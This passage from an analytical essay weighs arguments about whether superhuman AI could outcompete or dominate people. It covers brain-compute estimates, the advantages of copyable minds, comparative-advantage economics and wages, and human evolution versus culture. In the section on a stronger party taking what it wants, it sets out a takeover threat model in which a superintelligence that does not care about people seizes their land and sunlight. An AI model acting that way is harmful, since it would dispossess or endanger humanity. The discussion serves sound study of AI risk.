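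As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec once estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with a billion calculations per second, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer neural-network models, which imitate the retina more closely, lead to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these results less weight because the retina is unusually specialised and the newer models may do more arithmetic than the job requires.

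Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but a better builder might need far fewer.

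According to Nvidia's specifications, its B200 AI chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and draws about 1,000 watts. Dividing Carlsmith's figures by the chip's gives the following:

| Operations per second | Carlsmith's view | B200 chips at peak speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the signal count | 1/200 | 5 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | Probably enough | 1/2 | 500 watts |
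| 10¹⁷ | High end of the signal count | 50 | 50 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | Very unlikely to need more | 500,000 | 500 megawatts |

At the low end, the chip uses a quarter as much energy as a 20-watt brain. At 10¹⁵ operations per second it uses 25 times as much, and at 10²¹ it uses 25 million times as much. Carlsmith says these numbers "should be held lightly", since neuroscientists still can't reliably measure what a single neuron does with its inputs in a living animal.

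The table also leaves out memory. A B200 holds about 190 gigabytes, so storing Cannell's 10¹⁵ bits would take about 650 of them, even if half of one chip could do all the arithmetic. Cannell found a similar mismatch in the chips of 2021. Roughly a thousand of them could hold one brain-sized network, and together they had enough computing power to run a thousand copies of it at once. Current hardware therefore seems better suited to running many copies of a mind than to running just one.

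Even with enough hardware, developers would still have to create the software, which Carlsmith thinks may be very hard. In machine learning, they do this by training a network, which takes far more computation than running the trained network. He mentions an image-recognition network that took about a billion times more computation to train than it uses to classify one picture.

### Whether the brain is near the limit

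The physicist Seth Lloyd, whom Sotala cites, calculated that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is 10²⁵ times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. But nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's computer, and Cannell argues that conventional computers have little room to become more efficient than the brain.

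Cannell's argument begins with the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny unit of energy. He says a switch that used so little would be wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it would be wrong about 1% of the time, and he allows about 1 electronvolt for reliable computing. Wires also lose energy along their length, and the brain consists mostly of wiring. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that its synapses need about the same. Since the whole brain uses about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum power for its size.

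If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, engineers might have about two decades of hardware improvements left after machines first matched it, and AI systems might make those improvements much faster. Cannell expects a slower takeoff because he thinks most of the possible gains will already have been made by the time hardware matches the brain.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that Cannell's limits come from engineering, and that the laws of physics allow much lower energy use. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, even when high reliability is required. Moving information need not use energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any. Cannell had estimated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers with the brain's analogue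 method takes about 6,000 electronvolts, but the reply calculates that a digital method could use less than 0.32.

In the comments, Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which turn that energy into heat, and agreed that he should state the qualification more consistently. He doubts that computers able to recover the energy will be practical any time soon. The qualification settles much of the disagreement about physics. His estimate may be about right for the kinds of chip people know how to make, but it doesn't limit what someone might invent later.

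A machine can also use far more power than a brain. The brain evolved to run on what one person could find to eat, while a data centre can connect to a power station. One commenter told Cannell that developers could "just make more GPUs", the chips that run most AI. Cannell replied that this takes time, since Nvidia was not yet making a million high-end GPUs a year. Production has grown a great deal since then. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that the first step is to find algorithms as capable as the brain's, and that hardware as efficient as the brain's can come later.

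Cannell thinks machines will surpass the human level. By his estimate, the computing power that Nvidia sold in 2021 equalled that of about five million brains, more than the 3.6 million people born in the United States that year. He expects progress to be smooth and to transform the world, and he mainly argues against the idea that one AI could improve itself enormously overnight on its existing hardware.

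### Copying, editing and sharing minds

The software advantages Bostrom describes would matter even if machines never became more energy-efficient than brains. The clearest is that software can be copied. A child is born after nine months, needs two or three decades before it can do skilled work, and inherits nothing its parents learned. A new copy of a program retains everything the original learned and can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it.

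Copying one good researcher could therefore produce a whole workforce. The models Ord examines assume this when they calculate AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency. The supply of computers and electricity still limits the number of copies. A comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that all of the world's electricity, which it puts at just under 5 terawatts, would run 250 million AIs using 20 kilowatts each. At the 500 watts in the table above, it would run ten billion.

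Software is also easier to experiment on. With a brain emulation, Bostrom writes, researchers could add neurons to one region and see what happened, which would be very hard to do in a living person. Sotala suggests testing changes on thousands or even millions of copies and deleting those that got worse. He also describes a simpler trick for emulations, which is to save a copy of a worker who is rested and keen, and replace the worker with that copy whenever fatigue sets in. (Whether anyone ought to do this to a mind that might be conscious is another matter.)

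How useful it would be to edit a mind depends on how well the editor understands it. Sotala acknowledges this and warns that general intelligence may turn out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. Experience with neural networks supports his caution. Their developers can read and change every number in them, but Carlsmith notes that networks doing complex tasks are still hard to interpret. In practice, editing often means making a change and testing the result, which can work well but is slower than redesigning a machine from a blueprint.

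Bostrom also expects digital minds to share what they learn. A billion copies of a program might combine their databases every hour, so that each would know whatever any of them had found out. They would need a common format for memories, which Bostrom says the first brain emulations would not have. Sotala imagines minds passing single skills to each other, which would work only if a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. If what an engineer knows about bridges depends on thousands of other things she knows, it may be impossible to send that knowledge by itself.

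Goal coordination is a less certain advantage. Large groups of people cooperate badly partly because each member can let the others do the work. Bostrom argues that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. But copying a program does not guarantee a common goal. Two copies of the same negotiator, working for rival firms, would bargain against each other, and two copies that each cared only about their own survival would have a reason to fight over a computer that could run only one of them. Sotala also says that emulations of people might cooperate no better than people do now.

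The last advantage on the list is that a machine could have specialised mental circuits that people lack. People have such circuits for vision and melodies, and Bostrom suggests that a machine could have equally good ones for engineering or business strategy. Sotala mentions Yudkowsky's proposed "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code directly. Two programs that do the same job in different ways would look alike to it, much as a blue cup looks blue to us in any light. A machine might also avoid some human biases, though one that learned from human writing could pick up many of them.

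### What engineers could build, and what AI already does

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that the human brain is not the best mind that physics allows. Cannell agrees that unconventional computers could eventually be more efficient than the brain, and that brains are probably very inefficient at evolutionarily recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. The website of If Anyone Builds It says that physical law permits minds that think tens of thousands or even billions of times faster than people. This may be true, but it doesn't show how to build such a mind.

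There is reasonable evidence, but no proof, that engineers could design something better than the brain. They already make parts that are faster and more reliable than neurons, and they can greatly improve algorithms. Sotala reports that computers became 43 million times faster at one standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. However, a planning problem has a precise goal, so researchers can tell at once whether a new algorithm is better. They have no equally clear test for general intelligence.

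Bostrom thought in 2009 that imitating the brain was the more certain route to machine intelligence, because researchers could take apart the one system already known to have general intelligence. He also thought a less natural design might well succeed first. Even a small nervous system has proved hard to imitate. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations.

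AI companies have taken the less natural route of training large neural networks. MIRI argues that such methods don't stop at the human level, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any person. Go suits machines unusually well because its rules are exact and a program can play millions of games against itself. The example shows that training can take a system far past people on a task with clear scoring, but it is much weaker evidence about running a company, where a single decision may take years to judge.

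By 2026, AI systems already had several of the advantages on Bostrom's list. They write text and code far faster than any person, as MIRI notes. Developers routinely run many copies of them. OpenAI, for example, used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. A single model can answer questions about medicine, tax law and medieval history, which no human expert could do.

Machines are weaker at learning from few examples. Cannell estimates that a person encounters about 10 billion words by age 64. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, trained on about 100 billion, and newer models train on trillions. He grants that the comparison isn't quite fair, because people also learn from seeing and touching things. The gap is smaller in some games. He estimates that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, matched human Go champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional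 plays in ten years, but that it considered far more imagined positions per real move than a person does. Language models can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but this usually doesn't change the model itself.

Language models are also weak at continual learning, which means permanently retaining what they learn from each day's work. A new employee who finds out on Monday that a client hates phone calls still knows it on Friday. A language model normally stays the same between updates, so it can use that fact later only if somebody saves a note and includes it in the model's input. Copies can easily share notes, but a skill that takes months of practice is hard to put in a note. Training the model on new experience can teach it the skill, but neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bostrom's billion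 copies, which would share what they learn every hour, would have to avoid this problem with each update.

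## Absolute advantage and comparative advantage

The strengths in the previous section, such as faster signals and easy copying, could make machines better than people at particular tasks. Economists would call this an absolute advantage, though people sometimes call it a comparative one. A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with fewer resources than another producer can. It has a comparative advantage if it can make the good at a lower opportunity cost, meaning it gives up less of what else it could have made with the same resources.

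A machine could have an absolute advantage over people in everything, but not a comparative advantage in everything. Some writers conclude that people would have something worth selling to a superintelligence however far ahead it was. If they are right, the machine or its owner might have a reason to trade with people instead of pushing them aside.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI has enough computing power for ten hours of work a day, and a person also works ten hours. In an hour, the AI can write 20 small programs or translate ten documents, while the person can write one program or translate two documents. The AI has an absolute advantage in both jobs.

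The AI gives up two programs for each document it translates, while the person gives up half a program, so the person has the comparative advantage in translation. The AI has the comparative advantage in programming, because it gives up half a translation for each program it writes, while the person gives up two translations.

Without trade, the person and the AI might each spend five hours translating and five hours programming. Now suppose the person translates all day and trades 8 of the 20 translations for 8 of the AI's programs, while the AI moves half an hour from translation to programming.

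| | Programs | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| AI without trade | 100 | 50 |
| AI with trade | 102 | 53 |
| Person without trade | 5 | 10 |
| Person with trade | 8 | 12 |

Both now have more of both goods, although neither works longer or faster. Any price between half a program and two programs per translation would benefit both. This result comes from David Ricardo, a British economist of the early nineteenth century, who used it to explain why a country should trade even with a country that is worse at making everything.

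### The case for well-paid human work

The best-known application of Ricardo's result to AI is Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which imagines a future in which AI is better than people at every task. Smith argued that people could still have good jobs because computing power is always limited. Computing power used for one task can't be used for another, so its owners will save it for the most valuable work and pay people to do some of the rest. He compared this to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because his time is worth more spent on deals.

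In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so it makes more sense for the human to see the patient. Smith adds that if AI makes society extremely rich, people may be willing to pay $2,000 for the appointment.

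Smith claims only that this outcome is possible. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that the outcome depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. Readers had objected that computing power would become too cheap for its opportunity cost to matter. He replied that a richer society would also want more from AI, so the opportunity cost would keep rising no matter how much computing power there was.

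### What limits the wage

In the worked example, the AI needs 12 minutes to translate the two documents that take the person an hour, so nobody would pay more for the person's hour than for 12 minutes of the AI's time. The person can therefore earn up to $20 an hour if the AI costs $100 an hour, but only up to 20 cents if it costs $1. Even at 20 cents the person gains from trade, because that buys four programs and the person could have written only one in that hour.

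In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derived a general version of this limit. He assumed that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Wages then end up at or below the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work.

Restrepo also explains why AI would move into every essential job, even though Ricardo's reasoning might suggest that it would leave some to people. If people alone did some of these jobs, output there would stay about the same while output in the AI's jobs grew with the supply of chips. An economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of every essential kind of work, so computing power would move into the human jobs too. People might keep less essential work, such as hospitality or crafts, but only while their labor cost less than the computing power that could replace it.

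Smith and Restrepo agree that computing power will always have an opportunity cost, but disagree about whether that cost keeps rising. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of each unit of computing power falls towards a fixed level as the supply grows. Wages therefore eventually stop rising while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. He cites an estimate that computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴ operations per second. Ten billion people, at 10¹⁸ operations per second each, would add 10²⁸, or one part in 10²⁶ of the computers' total.

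Smith's doctor would lose her patients if computing power became cheap enough. Suppose the computing power for an AI appointment cost $50. A patient would gain $950 by seeing the AI, and the human doctor could not match that even by working for free, because her appointment is worth only $200. She would have to find work in which several hours of her time could replace one hour of the AI's, which is much easier to imagine in translation than in surgery.

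### How far wages could fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled a path to full automation in which machines take over simpler tasks first. At first this raises wages, because plentiful machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Later, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks and wages fall. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. They are lowest when machines can do 91% of tasks, before full automation.

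In the paper's main AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse until a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. With the paper's starting values, the final wage is a little over a third of the initial one. Meanwhile, economic growth rises to 18% a year, so people who own capital do very well. Smith accepts that the model predicts a sudden fall in wages, but points out that wages don't fall to zero.

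Restrepo seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But he starts from an economy with no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do about 60% of tasks and push wages up. In their model, the wage after full automation is the same as it would be if machines could do nothing, with other technology unchanged. The two results are therefore compatible, but the comparison that matters to someone with a job today is Korinek and Suh's, in which wages fall.

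Korinek and Suh find that wages can recover if AI also speeds up research, because the resulting technology can raise everyone's income. Wages can also recover if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, to keep labour scarce.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes another possibility, in which people earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every domain, because they are better at coordinating the work of others. But this requires the AI to be worse at coordination, which a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might not be. In one simulated path, the human coordinators keep their jobs as AI improves, but their wages fall, and other workers leave employment.

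Ricardo's result holds whether wages are high or low. It guarantees that people can do better by trading than by producing everything for themselves, but what they earn may still be too little to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks, at a fraction of today's pay, and the theory would still hold.

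### Land, energy and horses

Wages also have to pay for food and housing, which need land and energy. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper while energy, food and housing become more expensive. A worker's wages could then buy more computing each year but less food.

Korinek and Suh tested this by adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of all income. They used their most optimistic scenario for workers, in which some tasks always need people and wages would otherwise rise forever. With the fixed resource, wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarcer than capital. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) gives his personal guess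 of a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He says his argument is not airtight.

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their livelihood this way. Pulling things was still what they did best after motor vehicles arrived. But, as Smith explains, the land and labor needed to keep them had become more valuable for other purposes, so owners had the horses slaughtered. *What about the horses* adds that factories could produce engines faster and more cheaply than anyone could breed horses. Textbook examples of comparative advantage usually hold the number of workers fixed, as the example above did by giving the AI ten hours a day. But if a second AI costs less than the person's food and rent, an employer has good reason to buy it instead of hiring the person.

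Smith thinks people are safer than horses because building computers takes more than energy. He cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that chip production has its own bottlenecks. This is a good reason to expect computing power to stay scarce for some time. But Korinek and Suh point out that people can build more chip factories, whereas they can't make more land or minerals, so the scarcity may not last.

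Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of energy and usable land. He also argues that, even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources. That rise would help a farmer with 200 hectares much more than a tenant who owned nothing. Smith thinks most governments would tax AI's owners or limit its energy use before they let people starve, and he now favours laws to stop data centres taking too much land and power. People, unlike horses, can vote for such laws, but their protection would then come from the laws rather than from comparative advantage, which didn't save the horses.

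### When the stronger party can take what it wants

Owning land or voting for a tax helps the weaker party only if the stronger one respects property and law. Ricardo's result assumes that both sides can refuse a trade and keep what they have. A comment on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but one might do even better by killing the other and taking its possessions.

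Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who thought a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who asks. To keep the sunlight, people would have to offer the machine something worth more to it than what it could make with that sunlight. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that they could, and Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't imply it.

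He also mentions Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, one participant claimed that Europeans traded little with them, and another called this "wildly mistaken". The long history of the fur trade fits the second view, but trade did not stop Europeans from taking most of the land.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to a superintelligence that doesn't care about people. One that cared even slightly could support everyone with a small share of its resources. He calculates that human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth (growing food would take more). An obedient superintelligence might also leave people alone if its owners told it to. In either case, people would be safe even if they had nothing to sell.

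Some people argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies in *We don’t trade with ants* that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day. She thinks we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI can communicate with people, so this obstacle would not apply to trade between them.

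Grace acknowledges that we could have less to offer machines than ants have to offer us. Ants can do many things that people can't, but machines may eventually do everything that people can. She thinks even an unskilled creature could offer to get out of the way. If we could tell ants to leave the house or be killed, they would be better off leaving, and we would avoid the trouble of killing them. Both sides would gain from this trade, but the ants would gain only compared with being killed, and they would still lose their home.

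## Human evolution as evidence

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that a modest advantage in general intelligence let humans dominate other animals, comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same basic design. The two lines separated only about six million years ago. Yet people have walked on the Moon, and wild chimpanzees survive only where people leave them enough forest. If such a small change in the brain made so much difference, a similar step beyond the human brain might make as much difference again.

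The comparison supports the premise only if the two brains are that similar and the difference between them explains human power. Even then, machines might not follow the same pattern.

### How much the brains differ

In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Neuroscientists used to treat it as an exception among mammals, with 100 billion neurons and an unusually well-developed cortex. Her group developed a method that turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, which are much easier to count than cells in solid tissue. They found an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about as many as expected in a primate brain of that size.

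Humans owe much of their large number of neurons to being primates. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains grow, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large. In primates, it is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a brain the size of ours would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. Even the prefrontal region, which handles planning and abstract thought, contains the same proportion of neurons in humans as in other primates, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*.

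Herculano-Houzel also estimated neuron numbers for apes and extinct relatives of humans from the size of their brains or skulls:

| Species | Neurons (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 | Predicted |
| Gorilla | 33 | Predicted |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 | Predicted |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 | Predicted |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 | Predicted |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 | Predicted |
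| Modern humans | 86 | Counted |

The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only four brains, all from men (Goriely, 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). With so small a sample, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second study used the same method on five women's brains and implies an average of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. If chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many. That is close enough to threefold for the argument, although the chimpanzee figure is a prediction and a direct count would be better.

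Neuron numbers can't be the whole explanation for human power. Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal, but in 2014 her group counted 257 billion in an African elephant. Nearly all were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex had about 5.6 billion, while *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of roughly 16 billion for the human cortex. But the pilot whale that Cannell cites has more cortical neurons than humans. Whales have no hands and can't light fires, so they may have fewer ways to turn thinking into power.

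Much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans probably lies in how their brains work. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that if a bigger brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Like Bostrom, he doubts that evolution had time to build much new brain machinery. He adds that a mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, so complicated parts have to evolve in sequence. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. The change in anatomy was therefore modest, but nobody has a scale for measuring the change in ability.

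### Whether intelligence became harder to improve

Yudkowsky sees no sign in the fossils that the last steps towards the human brain were far harder for evolution than the earlier ones. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate over the whole period. If the last steps had been far harder, the next ones might be harder still, and our success would be a poor guide to intelligence beyond ours.

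Yudkowsky finds more evidence in the brain's energy use, about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking is worth little, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and leave more energy for, say, the immune system. Our ancestors' brains instead grew about fourfold as they became more efficient, so better brain designs must have made additional tissue more valuable. He compares this to cheaper lighting, which can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

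He also uses a standard result about how mutations spread. If a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage of s in a population of N, then approximately

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

time needed = 2 ln(N) / s generations

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or 220,000 years at 25 years per generation. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the one before, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. It didn't, so the benefits can't have shrunk very much.

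This is a good argument against sharply diminishing benefits to survival and reproduction, but those can differ from benefits to thinking, as Yudkowsky accepts. If people preferred the cleverest available mate, for example, a small mental advantage could bring a large reproductive one. Selection on brains also probably became stronger as early humans competed more with their wits, which could explain part of the steady growth. And natural selection may have stopped favouring larger brains fairly recently, since Neanderthals may have had bigger ones than we do. His evidence is better for ruling out a steep rise in difficulty before the human level than for showing what happens above it.

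Timing is also a problem for the argument, because human brains were about their present size long before people had much power over the planet. Anatomically modern humans appeared around 300,000 years ago and the first farmers lived around 12,000 years ago, so our species lived without farming for about 96% of its history, and without writing for even longer. A scientist who visited Earth 100,000 years ago would have found people with large brains and stone tools, and might not have predicted how much power they would gain.

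Before anyone farmed, hunter-gatherers had already spread to every continent except Antarctica and had probably helped wipe out many of the large animals they found there. Human biology also kept changing after farming began. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that the rate of genetic change has risen a hundredfold since then, though he suspects that much of the change concerned things like digesting milk and wheat. Even so, genetic change probably doesn't explain most of what happened between the first farms and the first nuclear reactor.

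### The case for culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead attributes human success mainly to cultural accumulation. He argues that each generation learns from the last and adds a little, so people inherit tools and methods that none of them could have invented alone.

One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia and ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in 1861. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but they copied only some of the steps for preparing it safely. They ate large meals of it and grew weaker, probably because badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, and a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Despite their large human brains and urgent need for food, the explorers couldn't work out in a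 few weeks the preparation method that the Yandruwandha had learned from earlier generations.

Henrich had earlier made the idea mathematical in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, everyone in a group of N people tries to learn a skill from the best person at it. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. But learners also vary, by an amount β, and occasionally one does better than the teacher. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

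β(ln N + 0.577) − α

A large group is more likely to contain a learner who improves on the teacher, so the skill can grow. In a small group, improvements are too rare to offset copying errors, and the skill declines. If α is nine times β, the group needs about 4,500 people to keep the skill from declining.

He applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argued that the few thousand people there gradually lost skills, including making bone tools, because their population was too small to sustain them. Other researchers dispute this and suggest that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they no longer needed them. Whatever happened in Tasmania, the model shows that two groups with identical brains could end up with very different technology.

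### Toddlers and apes

A comparison of humans and apes gives Henrich's view some support. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should outperform the apes on every kind of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from others, young children should be ahead mostly on social tasks, and the rest of the human advantage should come later, through culture.

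Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks over several days. The ten physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between hiding places, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The six social tasks included following a person's gaze, understanding what someone was trying to do, and solving a problem after watching a demonstration. These were some of the average scores:

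| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Following a gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were much better with the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. A large part of that gap comes from a single task, learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials. Without that task, the children would lead the chimpanzees on social tasks by about 69% to 49%.

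The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the test compared toddlers with much older animals. It can't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world, and plainly they don't. Herrmann and colleagues chose such young children because schooling and written language had not yet influenced them, and they think older children pull ahead by absorbing their culture. But some human abilities may also mature late.

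Herrmann and colleagues also acknowledge that humans designed and ran the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage, though earlier studies with these social tasks had found no sign that it mattered. They also point out that the children did better on three of the four tasks about physical causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. What sets humans apart might therefore be a broader ability to understand causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts.

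Social skill alone isn't enough to build up a culture. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks, though worse on physical ones, and they have never built up a culture of their own. People probably needed social skill together with ape-level reasoning, hands, and perhaps other advantages.

The experiment is evidence against Bostrom's use of the phrase "general intelligence", at least for small children. It is much weaker evidence against his broader claim that the human advantage comes from our brains, because learning from a demonstration also depends on the brain. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, a fairly specific mental change gave humans access to culture, and culture accounts for much of the rest of that advantage.

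### Dividing the credit

Yudkowsky treats culture as the main objection to his own argument. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, but the more writing and large populations account for this difference, the less of it is due to better brains. Learning to pass on knowledge may also have been a one-time gain. If most of the human advantage came from that gain, there is no reason to expect a machine with a somewhat better brain than ours to make a second one of the same size.

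He answers that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. Even if someone could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that we are far past the threshold, and says we could be 1% over it rather than 99%. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and text, while a machine might pass on a complete skill.

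The first 1% of knowledge sharing might still be worth more than all the rest. Yudkowsky imagines a world in which a thousand minds that share a little knowledge outcompete a hundred million that share none, but a thousand that share perfectly can't outcompete a hundred million that share a little. Against this, he points to the printing press, which came long after speech and writing. The industrial revolution that followed it seems to have brought larger gains than either of them. How much of that revolution was due to printing is debatable, but the example suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge can keep bringing gains.

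Brains and culture are also hard to separate because culture probably helped to build the brain. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the human brain needs roughly 516. Modern humans have about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, and the extra 360 kilocalories a day would be hard to get from an ape's diet of raw food. She thinks cooking may have made this possible, because cooked food provides more energy and takes less time to eat. People learn to cook from each other, so if she is right, culture allowed larger brains, which could then support more culture. There is then no correct way to say how much of the result is due to each.

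Brain size alone did not determine which humans took over the world. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, hunted large animals and made glue from birch bark, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory.

It is uncertain why modern humans survived and Neanderthals did not. Neanderthal brains may have worked differently from ours in some way that skulls don't preserve. Henrich suggests that Neanderthals could have been individually as clever as modern humans, or even cleverer, but lived in smaller and more scattered groups that could not sustain such complex technology. Changes in climate and bad luck may also have contributed. Around 100,000 years ago, modern humans and Neanderthals in the Middle East were making much the same stone tools, so whatever advantage our ancestors had took a long time to show. This is equally consistent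 with a small mental difference that compounded and with a difference in population.

### From evolution to AI

Even if a small change in the brain made humans powerful, AI developers might not come across a similar change by surprise. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favored skill at it. A chimpanzee succeeds by finding food and mates and by managing its position in the group. These abilities overlap only partly with the ones that make humans powerful, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at science or at accumulating culture but that natural selection would have done little to favor.

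AI companies do try to build systems that are useful for science and technology, and they test for it constantly. If a simple change could make a chimpanzee-level system far more useful, developers would probably make it early. Christiano therefore expects AI to become useful gradually, without a sudden jump like the one from apes to humans. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later post, calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and describes it as influential but disappointingly little discussed.

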